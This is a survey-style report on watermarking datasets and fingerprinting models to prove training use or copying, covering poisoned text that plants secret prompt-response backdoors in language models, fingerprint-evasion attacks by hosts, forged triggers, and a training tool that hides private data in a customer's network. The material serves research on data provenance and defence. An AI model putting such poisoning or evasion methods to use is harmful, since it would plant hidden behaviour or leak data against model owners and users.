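The student learns the task from the teacher's answers, but the public pictures don't contain the owner's secret pattern, so the teacher rarely shows how it responds to it. The researchers tried this on 11 ways of identifying a dataset. All 11 tests detected the teacher and none detected the student. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

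| Mark | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Trigger works 100% of the time | 1.4% |
| Untargeted backdoor | Trigger works 95.5% of the time | 1.7% |
| Radioactive data | p = 0.003 | p = 0.95 |
| Domain watermark | p ≈ $10^{-22}$ | p = 1.00 |
| Isotope | p = 0.003 | p = 0.28 |

With these five marks, the student was less accurate than the teacher by under one point. Radioactive data had survived ordinary distillation in 2020, but Zhu and colleagues chose the pictures and the training specifically to keep marks from passing to the student. They didn't test taggants, which may well fail too because the student isn't trained on the noise images or the altered training images.

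Removing the mark reduces accuracy more when no public pictures resemble the stolen ones. The student model lost two to six percentage points of accuracy on facial expressions and medical scans. When the researchers used only pictures of traffic signs to copy a CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell to 67%. Marking therefore protects a specialist dataset somewhat better than a collection of everyday objects.

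Someone who trains a model on a stolen dataset may evade detection without intending to. In the same study, training a teacher with mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training images, was enough to raise the isotope test's p-value to 0.30. Accuracy stayed at 94%.

No mark is likely to survive every change to the data. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), which marks text by rephrasing it, acknowledges that someone who can rewrite the data freely can erase every statistical trace. The paper therefore presents the mark as a tool for audits and doesn't claim that it stops a determined adversary.

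### Forged claims

An accused company can also challenge the evidence without removing the mark. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that has trained on a dataset with a backdoor mark and learns of the mark only when the owner accuses it. The company searches the published dataset for images with unusual fine detail, a method that identified marked images with 90% to 100% accuracy across six kinds of trigger. The company then trains a small network to produce a new trigger that looks quite different from the original but has the same effect on the company's model and no effect on a clean one.

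The forged trigger passed the owner's test about as well as the real one, and sometimes better. With one faint trigger on ImageNet, the real version worked 81% of the time and the forgery 87%. The company can claim that the backdoor is its own, or that the owner's trigger isn't unique, and the test can't be used to determine who is right.

The owner can prevent this with a hash, a short code computed from a file so that nobody can find a different file with the same code. Before releasing the dataset, the owner hashes the trigger and target label and registers the result with a timestamping service. In a dispute, the owner reveals the trigger and label, and anyone can check that they match the hash and that the hash is older than the company's model. The company can't produce an equally old hash for a trigger it has only just made.

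A timestamp doesn't protect innocent developers from a dishonest owner, who could register a trigger that fools almost any classifier and then accuse any developer. The optimised trigger that worked on 93% of pictures in an unmarked model is an example. To rule this out, the owner would also have to show that they drew the secret at random, for example by deriving it from a public lottery result announced before the dataset's release.

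## Marking text so that its use in training a language model can be shown

A writer who suspects that a company trained a language model on their work can test how well the model predicts the text. Good predictions may mean that the text was in the training data, but some texts are easy to predict anyway, and nobody knows how well the same model would have predicted this text without training on it. The writer can get much better evidence by adding a randomly chosen mark before publishing, because they can then calculate the chance of a false accusation, as with radioactive data for images. Such marks have worked in experiments, mostly on small models. They usually have to appear in hundreds of documents, and most of the tests need the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't reveal.

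### Why a low loss is weak evidence

The simplest membership inference test guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some cut-off. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried such tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found they performed poorly. They give two reasons. Language models train on a huge amount of text but go over it only once or a few times, so any one text leaves little trace. Training text is also hard to distinguish from other text, because new documents often resemble old ones.

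Several earlier tests had seemed to work because of how researchers chose the texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a comparison for Pythia, a family of open models, in which the training texts dated from before 2023 and the others from after it. A model is worse at predicting text about recent events, whether or not it trained on a particular article, so the test only distinguished old text from new. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple methods that examined only the texts, without using a model, told the two sets apart better than the published attacks did.

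*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (October 2026), a paper on models for tables of data, repeats each test on a second model trained on entirely different data. It counts only accuracy above what the test achieves on that second model as evidence that the data was used in training.

Better tests help somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to learn what loss to expect on a text when a model has or hasn't trained on it, but their test's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random other text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found that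 the tests work on language models only when they combine evidence from many documents, which might help a newspaper but not the author of one article.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that even a test that works well in the laboratory can't convince a court. To know the false accusation rate, the owner of the disputed text would have to retrain the company's model without it, probably several times. Testing the model on other unseen texts doesn't measure this rate. Suppose half of all models would have a low loss on a certain poem without training on it, but a high loss on every other unseen poem. Testing on the other poems would give a false accusation rate of zero, when the true rate for this poem is one in two.

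Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts is a fairer test, but a model can still learn the published article's wording from other texts that quote or discuss it, without training on the article itself.

### Publishing one mark out of a thousand

A random draw removes the need to retrain the model. The owner lists 1,000 possible marks, such as strings of random characters, picks one at random and publishes it with the text. Later they compute the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 and rank them from lowest to highest. If the model did not train on the published mark, the draw had nothing to do with the model, and the mark is equally likely to land at any rank. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule for $N$ possible marks:

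$$P(\text{published mark is among the } k \text{ lowest losses}) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

If the published mark ranks first out of 1,000, the p-value is 1/1,000. As with image marks, the owner has to draw the mark at random and use the first draw. The owner must also keep the unused marks off the web.

The p-value can't be lower than one divided by the number of marks compared, so owners benefit from a long list of possible marks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article, allowing a billion alternatives. Many researchers instead compare the mark with a sample of alternatives and report how many standard deviations its loss lies below their average. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value below 0.05 if the losses roughly follow a bell curve.

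### Traps and random strings

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps so that they could recognise copies. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tests the same idea on books. The researchers used a separate language model to write "trap" passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted each one between 1 and 1,000 times into a single book. They added 7,500 such books to the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens.

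Existing tests on books without traps gave an AUC of 0.51 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Traps of 50 tokens repeated 100 times didn't help. Traps of 100 tokens raised the AUC to 0.64 with 100 repetitions and 0.75 with 1,000. Traps worked better when their text was harder to predict.

An AUC of 0.75 means that a published trap outranks about three quarters of the unused traps on average, which gives a typical p-value of around 0.25. A single author would have almost no evidence, though a publisher could combine the results for many books. The trap also takes up a lot of space, because a hundred tokens repeated 1,000 times are 100,000 tokens, about as many as the average book in the experiment contained. Meeus and colleagues suggest hiding traps in web pages, and they confirmed that a crawler of the kind Common Crawl uses collects text that readers can't see.

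A mark is easier to detect if the owner spreads it over many documents. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added the same random string to the end of every document in a collection and trained models with up to 410 million parameters. Marking more than about 200 documents made detection only slightly easier. Longer strings were easier to detect, because the average loss over many characters varies less by chance. More training data weakened the mark in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly at all in the largest one.

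Wei and colleagues also tested a much larger model without training it. Web pages about programming contain many hashes, which are nearly random strings, and some of them recur. They looked up how often certain hashes occurred in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and compared the model's loss on them with its loss on new random strings. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. For some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, the loss was more than ten standard deviations below the average for random strings after only 12 occurrences. Two other hashes occurred often but gave weak results because most of the copies were in the same document.

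The second mark replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers see no difference, but the model receives different tokens. The method chooses at random which letters to replace in each word. The mark was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters. It weakened when several owners used the method, because the model then learned many odd spellings of the same words.

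### Rephrased copies

Lookalike letters can make text less useful to software. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) found in *STAMP Your Content* that these letters cut one model's score on a set of trivia questions from 69% to 44%. Their method, STAMP, changes the wording instead. A language model rewrites each text several times, and the owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. A model trained on the published versions should predict them slightly better than the private ones.

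Each version also carries a keyed watermark. At every step, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random "green" part of the vocabulary, and the rewriting model favours green tokens. Different keys therefore lead to different word choices. For text $i$ with $m$ private versions, the owner computes

$$d_i = \text{PPL}(\text{published}_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{PPL}(\text{private}_{i,j})$$

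where PPL is the suspect model's perplexity. A paired t-test then checks whether $d_i$ is below zero on average. Comparing a human original with a rewritten version would be unfair, because language models tend to find machine-written text easier to predict in any case.

Rastogi and colleagues further trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on 6.7 billion tokens. These included marked versions of four sets of exam-style questions, each appearing once and making up less than 0.001% of the data. The test for training on each set gave p-values from 0.0007 to 0.000007. Without the keyed watermark, the p-values were 18 to 210 times higher. The test also detected 500 research paper abstracts, with a p-value of about $10^{-12}$, and 44 newsletter posts, with a p-value of 0.002.

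So STAMP needs no repetition, but needs several hundred texts or paragraphs. The owner also has to accept the new wording. When authors reviewed rewritten versions of 40 of their own abstracts, they accepted or preferred 28, and asked for minor edits to 11 and major edits to one.

The t-test is best justified when the owner draws the published version separately for each text. With one key for a whole collection, a model might happen to predict that key's green words well everywhere. The researchers checked for this by testing the same keys on similar texts outside the training data, and got p-values between 0.07 and 0.73, which gave no sign of a false accusation.

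### Invented facts

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, hid made-up facts instead of made-up strings. One was about Heritage Pie, a dessert from Argentina containing pheasant, okra and papaya. Another language model wrote many different documents about it. To test for the mark, the owner compares the model's loss on the original invention with its loss on random variants, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey. Four attributes drawn from lists of 50 can combine in $50^4 = 6.25$ million ways, so a model is very unlikely to favour the original combination by luck.

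In a model with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents were enough for a significant result. The mark weakened as the researchers added more ordinary text. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo on another 100 million tokens with 1,000 of the documents mixed in. Its loss on the invention was then 5.4 standard deviations below the average for the variants, and still 4.6 below after fine-tuning on trivia questions.

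When asked about the pie, the fine-tuned model named the right country or ingredient 76.5% of the time, far above chance, so the owner doesn't need access to its probabilities. But the documents made up roughly 0.5% of the text in that last stage of training, a far larger share than any owner could expect in a commercial model's pretraining data. The method also puts false statements on the web, though Cui and colleagues would hide them from human readers.

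### A secret that isn't in the text

An owner who checks whether a model repeats a planted string would find nothing if the developer had stopped the model from repeating its training data word for word. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by teaching the model a secret that never appears in the training text. The method adapts the same group's taggants for images. The owner picks two random sequences of tokens, one as the secret prompt and one as the secret response, then writes poisoned text whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for learning that response.

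Tokens can't be changed in small steps the way pixels can, so the researchers start with a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, use the gradient to adjust the weights, and then sample real tokens from the mixture.

To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the response are among the model's 20 most likely choices at that token's position. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the probability that a token is among them by chance is 20/49,136, or about 0.0004. If 17 of 20 response tokens are among them, the p-value is about $3 \times 10^{-55}$.

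Bouaziz and colleagues got a p-value of about $10^{-55}$ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using four secret sequences of five tokens each. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and scores on standard tests didn't change noticeably. Poison designed on a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. However, the owner must know the developer's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, and train a language model of their own. The researchers didn't test whether the secret survives post-training.

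### Deduplication, filters and rewriting

Developers remove repeated text, which is a problem for marks that rely on repetition. Cui and colleagues tried three filters on a small dataset. The first deletes long passages that occur in more than one document. It removed about half of the repeated 100-token passages but missed the random strings, which were only 10 characters long. It might catch longer strings, such as the 80-character ones in Wei's larger tests. The second filter searches for pairs of nearly identical documents and caught no marks. The third, designed to find marks, searches for phrases that are both frequent and hard to predict. It exposed the random strings and the repeated passages but did not distinguish the documents about invented facts from ordinary text.

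Meeus and colleagues reply that most developers remove only whole duplicate documents, because searching terabytes of text for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. Owners can also vary the mark. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) uses near-copies of a trap instead of exact ones, though models memorise varied text less strongly. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with rarer synonyms, which leaves no repeated string to delete. *SLIM* (January 2026) is designed for owners who can mark only a little of the data and can only query the model.

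The poison in *Winter Soldier*, by contrast, needs few copies, but it reads as gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rejected every piece. Filters for pretraining data would probably remove it.

Rewriting the training data is a more general threat. Graf and colleagues found that it usually removes random text but often leaves fluent claims intact. Random strings, lookalike letters and the *Winter Soldier* poison are therefore unlikely to survive, while invented facts have the best chance. STAMP depends on exact wording, so rewriting should weaken it severely.

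| Mark | Largest model with planted marks | Amount of marked text in the tests | Most obvious way to remove it | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright trap | 1.3 billion parameters | 100 tokens, repeated 1,000 times in a book | Deleting repeated passages | Probabilities |
| Random string or lookalike letters | 410 million | About 200 documents | Filtering odd characters | Probabilities |
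| Rephrased copies | 1 billion | Several hundred texts, once each | Rewriting | Probabilities |
| Invented fact | 7 billion | 256 to 1,000 documents | Searching for the invention, if the developer knows it | Text |
| Secret response | 1.4 billion | Under 0.005% of tokens | A quality filter | Top 20 tokens |

### Evidence in court

*The New York Times*'s lawsuit over ChatGPT uses a different kind of evidence. Wei and colleagues report that a key part of this evidence is ChatGPT's ability to reproduce long passages from the newspaper's articles. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence too, since a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long passage word for word without training on it. But a newspaper's articles may have many copies across the web, and models can't reproduce most of the texts they train on. A mark would be most useful to owners of texts that models can't reproduce.

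Of the experiments above, the BLOOM one comes closest to an audit of somebody else's large model. It was easier than auditing a commercial model because BLOOM's probabilities and most of its training data are public. An owner has to add a mark before a developer collects the text, so marks can't settle disputes about articles already in a training set. Even a very low p-value shows only that the model trained on the marked text, which the developer may have got from a pirated copy on another site.

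### Traces of watermarked chatbots

Some companies watermark the text their models write, so that people can recognise it later. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that this watermark also leaves a trace in other models that train on the text. Developers often fine-tune on a stronger model's answers, a form of distillation that the stronger model's owner may have forbidden.

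The watermark uses green tokens, as in STAMP. In Sander's main experiments, the key and the two preceding tokens determined which random quarter of the vocabulary was green. A model that trains on the watermarked output learns to slightly favour green tokens after the same pairs. The owner collects a large amount of text from the suspect model and counts the green tokens. A model that did not train on the output should produce them 25% of the time. With 600,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the count is $\sqrt{600{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 335$, so a rise to 25.24% gives a p-value of about $10^{-5}$.

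The owner has to count each combination of tokens only once and ignore any that are in the prompt, because the prompts contain watermarked text and a model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt. When the researchers skipped this step, models that had not been trained on the watermarked text got average p-values below $10^{-30}$.

Sander and colleagues had one model with 7 billion parameters write 100,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned another of the same size on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary examples. The smallest share they could detect depended on what the owner knew:

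- If the owner had a record of the watermarked examples, 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough for a p-value below $10^{-10}$, even when the suspect model returned only text.
- Without such a record, but with access to the model's probabilities, 5% gave a p-value below $10^{-5}$.
- With neither, the watermarked share had to be at least 10%, and the test took about 10,000 queries.

Fine-tuning the suspect model again on human text raised the p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which weakened the evidence but didn't remove it. Paraphrasing the answers before training might remove more of it. The evidence was also much weaker when the watermark's green list depended on more preceding tokens. When all the training text was watermarked, the p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with one preceding token and 0.04 with four.

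Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 mark the text they generate, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marking applies worldwide. The machine learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that Claude's word choices depend on a secret key and recent tokens, much as in the watermarks that Sander and colleagues tested. Anthropic might therefore be able to detect whether a rival has fine-tuned a model on Claude's answers. Android Authority reports that Claude's watermark is weaker in factual passages, where there are fewer ways to word a sentence, so the trace could be fainter than in the experiments.

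A positive test would still not prove deliberate distillation. People post chatbot answers online, and Axios points out that a press release written by a person may carry the watermark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. As more of this text reaches the web, developers who have never queried Claude will train on it. Anthropic would then need to show that the trace is stronger than training on ordinary web data would produce, or find other evidence that the rival copied its model.

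## Recognising a copied model

A company that sells access to a model, or publishes one under a licence, may suspect that a rival's product is a copy. The rival may have fine-tuned the original's parameters, merged them with another model's, or trained a new model on the original's answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions Llama3-V, which was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without credit. People tested Llama3-V with fingerprint queries, and the scrutiny led to its withdrawal in 2024.

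Comparing two models' parameters does not always show whether one was derived from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far other models' parameters were from those of Llama 2. By one measure, eleven models derived from Llama 2 were between 0.7 and 189 away, and three unrelated models fell within that range, between 115 and 145 away. A rival who offers access to a model only over the internet also keeps its parameters hidden, which prevents the comparison.

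Owners look for inputs to which the original model and its copies give the same unusual answer. They can search for such inputs after the model is trained, or train the model to give unusual answers to inputs they choose. Both methods can distinguish copies from independent models, but a rival who expects the test can usually evade it, and a dishonest owner can make an independent model look like a copy.

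### Mistakes that only copies share

A thief without labels of their own trains the copy on the original's answers, so the copy learns some of the original's mistakes. An independent model learns from true labels and makes somewhat different mistakes. Lukas and colleagues look for slightly altered pictures that the original and its copies misclassify in the same way, while independent models don't. They call these pictures conferrable adversarial examples, and score each picture $x$ and wrong label $t$ by

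$$\text{Confer}(x, t) = T_{\text{copies}}(x, t)\,\big(1 - T_{\text{independent}}(x, t)\big)$$

where $T$ is the share of models in a group that give $x$ the label $t$. If 90% of copies and 20% of independent models do so, the score is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A picture that fools every model scores zero.

The owner makes and uses the fingerprint as follows:

1. Train 18 copies on labels from the original model, and 18 independent models on the true labels.
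2. Adjust the pixels of ordinary pictures, within a limit, to raise the score while keeping the original and the copies in agreement.
3. Keep the pictures that score at least 0.95. With 18 models in each group, a single exception lowers the score to $17/18 \approx 0.944$, so every copy has to give the wrong label and no independent model may.
4. Send the pictures to the suspect model and count how often it gives the expected wrong label.

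The pictures work less well on models that the owner didn't train. On CIFAR-10, with the smallest changes to the pixels, new copies gave the expected label 85% of the time and new independent models 42%. Independent models match so often partly because the fingerprint contains many natural confusions, such as between cats and dogs. The gap was still wide enough for a fingerprint of about 100 pictures to separate copies from independent models perfectly in a test on ten unseen models (AUC 1.0, compared with 0.63 for an older method). Ten models are too few to show that false accusations are rare.

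The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, pruning and several ways of training a copy from the original's outputs, including copies with a different architecture. Adversarial training removed it. Copies trained that way were as accurate as the original but matched only 15% of the fingerprint, below the 75% threshold. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet also removed it if the thief had CIFAR-10 images. Many developers start from a pretrained network, so a thief might remove the fingerprint unintentionally.

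Although Geiping and colleagues cite this method among the possible goals of poisoning, the owner never changes the original model or its training data. The original therefore loses no accuracy, and the owner can make a fingerprint even after somebody has stolen the model. But because the owner didn't choose the mistakes at random, the owner can only estimate from experiments how often a model that wasn't copied would share them.

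### Secret pictures with random labels

An owner who chooses labels at random has to train the model to give them, which creates a backdoor that the owner can use to identify the model. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label, such as "automobile". They added two of these pictures to every training batch of 100. The finished CIFAR-10 network gave the assigned label for all 100 pictures, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 93.8%, compared with 93.4% for an unmarked network.

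With ten classes, an independent model matches each random label about one time in ten. The chance that it matches at least 50 of the 100 is about $6 \times 10^{-24}$, so matching only half of the labels would still be strong evidence of copying.

Marks that the researchers trained into a network from the start survived four kinds of fine-tuning almost intact. Marks added to a finished network were weaker. The researchers also retrained a marked ImageNet network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, and it still gave 24% of the secret labels, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. To test this, they had to restore the network's original final layer, which an owner can't do without the suspect model's parameters.

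A thief might train a stolen model on their own secret pictures and then claim to own it. When Adi and colleagues tried this, further fine-tuning weakened the thief's mark much more than the owner's. The owner can also register a hash of the secret pictures and their labels before releasing the model, as with dataset marks.

Training a new model on the original's answers removes the mark more effectively. Lukas and colleagues cite work by Shafieinejad and colleagues in which this kind of mark didn't survive.

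### Instructional fingerprints for language models

For a language model, the secret can be a prompt and its answer. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, the publisher makes ten prompts from random pieces of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, and trains the model to answer each with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The training data also includes 50 ordinary instructions and answers, which keep the model from losing its other abilities. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on these 60 examples took less than a minute.

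The researchers fingerprinted 11 models and then fine-tuned them on 15,000 to 73,000 ordinary examples, as a customer might. All ten secrets survived in every model, but only with the version of the method that requires access to the suspect model's parameters. That version changes the original model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) and trains a small extra component that the publisher keeps private. To test a suspect, the publisher combines the suspect's embeddings with the private component and the rest of the originally published model. The result therefore depends only on how much the suspect's embeddings have changed, and some common kinds of fine-tuning don't change them at all.

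If the suspect model is only available over the internet, the publisher needs a version of the method that trains the whole model. With short prompts, 10 of the 11 models kept only 32% to 44% of their secrets. Putting the secrets in a longer dialogue and training only on the answers raised the share kept to 100% in 11 of 12 fine-tuned models and 75% in the other. But 2 of the 12 also gave the secret answer to 20% and 36% of prompts that resembled the real ones, which makes the secret easier to guess.

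Later tests were less favourable. *CTCC* (2025) found that fingerprints of this type didn't survive further fine-tuning in Llama 2 or Llama 3, and *KinGuard* (2026) also found them unreliable. Both papers propose competing methods, which is a reason to treat their criticism with caution, but their findings are consistent with the poor results for short prompts.

### Hiding a whole message in a network

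A mark can also carry a message, such as the owner's name. In *Robust and Verifiable Information Embedding Attacks to Deep Neural Networks*, Jia, Wang and Gong (2020) studied a malicious use, in which the supplier of a training tool hides facts about a customer's private data in the customer's own network. Once the customer puts the network online, the supplier queries it and reads the message.

The tool generates pictures of random noise from a secret starting number, so that the supplier can recreate them later. It then writes the message in their labels. With ten classes, each label can hold three bits: label 0 means 000, label 1 means 001, and so on up to label 7 for 111. A message of 4,000 bits needs 1,334 pictures. The tool adds the labelled pictures to the training data, and the network memorises them because it has spare capacity.

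Customers often fine-tune or prune a network before using it, which damages the message. Jia and colleagues tried eight such alterations, and seven of them caused errors in 0.7% to 10.5% of the bits. An error-correcting code adds redundancy so that the reader can repair such damage. The simplest code writes every bit three times and takes the majority. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are:

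$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

That is an error rate of 2.8% per bit, so about 112 of the 4,000 bits would be wrong instead of 400. Writing each bit five times would still leave about 34 errors.

The researchers used a turbo code, a type of error-correcting code common in mobile phone networks. It computes check bits from the message and more from a shuffled version. Each check bit depends on several message bits, so the decoder can combine the check bits to locate errors. Encoding made the message five times as long, the same as fivefold repetition, but the researchers recovered every bit after all eight alterations. The code lowered the network's accuracy by at most one further percentage point.

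They also added a 32-bit checksum, a short number computed from the message. A randomly damaged message has about a one in four billion chance of passing this check, so the supplier can stop querying as soon as the checksum matches. Getting a match took between 1,344 and 6,726 queries. At the commercial price quoted in the paper, 6,726 queries would cost about $3.40.

The eight alterations didn't include training a new network on the old one's answers, which would probably remove the message too.

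### Merged and distilled models

Developers often merge two or more models with the same architecture by combining their parameters, which dilutes any mark that only one of them has. Studies disagree about how well instructional fingerprints survive this. *KinGuard* merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 with a mathematics model and found that the fingerprint quickly disappeared. In Mistral, *DNF* (2026) found the same type of fingerprint fairly robust, and *ForgetMark* (2026) found that it partly survived. The choice of model may explain the difference. *RouteMark* (2025) cites earlier work in which small changes to the proportions of a merge considerably weakened fingerprints.

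Results for Chain & Hash, which uses natural-sounding questions as its secrets, are more consistent. *CTCC* reports that the Chain & Hash fingerprint stopped working even when the marked model made up 80% of the merged one. *DNF* found that it largely vanished at 50% to 60%. Rare strings seem to survive merging better, probably because the other model has learned nothing about them, but they are also easier for a filter to detect.

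Newer methods that compare the internal activity of two models need no mark. *FNF* (2026) treats the activity of a merged model as a mixture of signals, separates them, and matches them to the original models. *AttnDiff* (2026) also tested FuseLLM, which combines three other models by distilling their output probabilities. Comparing parameters gave a similarity of nearly 1 with Llama 2, which has the same kind of parameters, but only 0.02 and 0 with the other two sources. *AttnDiff* gave those two 0.80 and 0.79. Such scores are useful only if unrelated models reliably score lower, and the owner needs the suspect's parameters to compute them. For a text model behind an API, watermarking the output of the owner's model may work better, because the watermark leaves a trace in models trained on that output.

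### Hosts who expect the test

Fine-tuning and merging can damage a fingerprint by accident. Nasery and colleagues studied deliberate attacks by a host who wants to serve a stolen language model to customers undetected. The host knows which type of fingerprint the owner uses, but not the secret itself. The researchers designed attacks on ten fingerprinting methods. With eight of them, the owner could verify none of the secrets after the attack, and with the other two, verification failed for 94% and 65% of the secrets. The model remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers as before.

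The attacks exploited four weaknesses. Some tests require an exact answer, some secret prompts look unnatural, some marks leave a statistical pattern that the host can learn, and some models assign unusually high probability to the secret answer. The last weakness is hard to fix because ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to erase an answer that the model has learned less firmly.

These results are much worse for owners than those of the earlier tests, which mostly covered changes that an honest customer might make. *iSeal* (2025) argues that a mark stored entirely in the model is always at risk from anyone who has the parameters, so it keeps part of its secret in a separate encoder.

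### False claims of ownership

A match is evidence of copying only if independent models rarely match. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest accuser can break this assumption while appearing to follow the rules. The accuser makes adversarial images that fool many models in the same way and registers them as a fingerprint before the victim's model exists, so a timestamp doesn't expose the accuser.

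The accuser can abuse conferrable examples by leaving out the step that makes independent models disagree. They can abuse secret pictures by using adversarial pictures in place of abstract ones with random labels. The tiny probability of a chance match then no longer applies, because the labels are not random.

The researchers tested this on models whose architecture and training data both differed from the accuser's. They set each threshold at the average score of known independent models and known copies.

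| Innocent model | Threshold for secret pictures | Threshold for conferrable examples | Match with the dishonest fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.0% | 57.5% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet network, ten classes | 23.5% | 30.0% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service | 42.4% | 28.5% | 68.4% |

The accuser would have won every time, including against Amazon, whose architecture and training data the researchers didn't know. Making the pictures took less than 15 minutes, not counting the time to train the few models used to design them. A developer can defend a model with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the match from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also reduced accuracy by three points, and the match was still above the threshold for secret pictures.

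*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods. It proposes requiring the model's responses to match a signature specified in advance, which leaves a dishonest accuser less freedom. Language models pose a further problem, since unrelated ones may give the same answer to a natural question just because they learned the same facts. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) looks for answers that are unlikely given the original question but likely after a small change to it. It computes both likelihoods from the protected model alone, so the owner still has to check how other models respond. The paper, from August 2026, describes verifying a model's origin as an unsolved problem.

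### What a court or platform would need

As in disputes over datasets, a court should ask for an early enough timestamp and for evidence of how the owner chose the fingerprint. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge could generate the secret inputs, or train several independent models and reject the claim if those models also match the fingerprint. Training them takes a lot of computation, but a court would need to do it only when there is a dispute. The judge should also set the threshold before seeing the result.

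The independent models should include some that are related to the suspect model. Suppose two companies each fine-tune Llama 2, and one later searches its finished model for inputs to use as a fingerprint. Those inputs may reflect mistakes that both models inherited from Llama 2, and a match would then show only that both were built from it.

A court can also order the host to hand over the parameters, and a platform that distributes the suspect model already has them. Examiners could then run the model themselves, without the host's filters, and use the tests that need parameters. They would have to confirm that the parameters belong to the model the host offers to customers.

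An owner who reveals the secret pictures to prove ownership may not be able to use them again, because anybody can then train a model to forget them. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several sets of pictures and revealing one per dispute, or using a zero-knowledge proof to convince the court without disclosing the pictures. They left a practical version of that proof as an open problem.

The owner also has to show that the copying broke a licence or a law, since many licences permit fine-tuned versions. A match doesn't identify who took the model. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a leaked proprietary model on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. A product built on that download would match the original even if its developer played no part in the leak.
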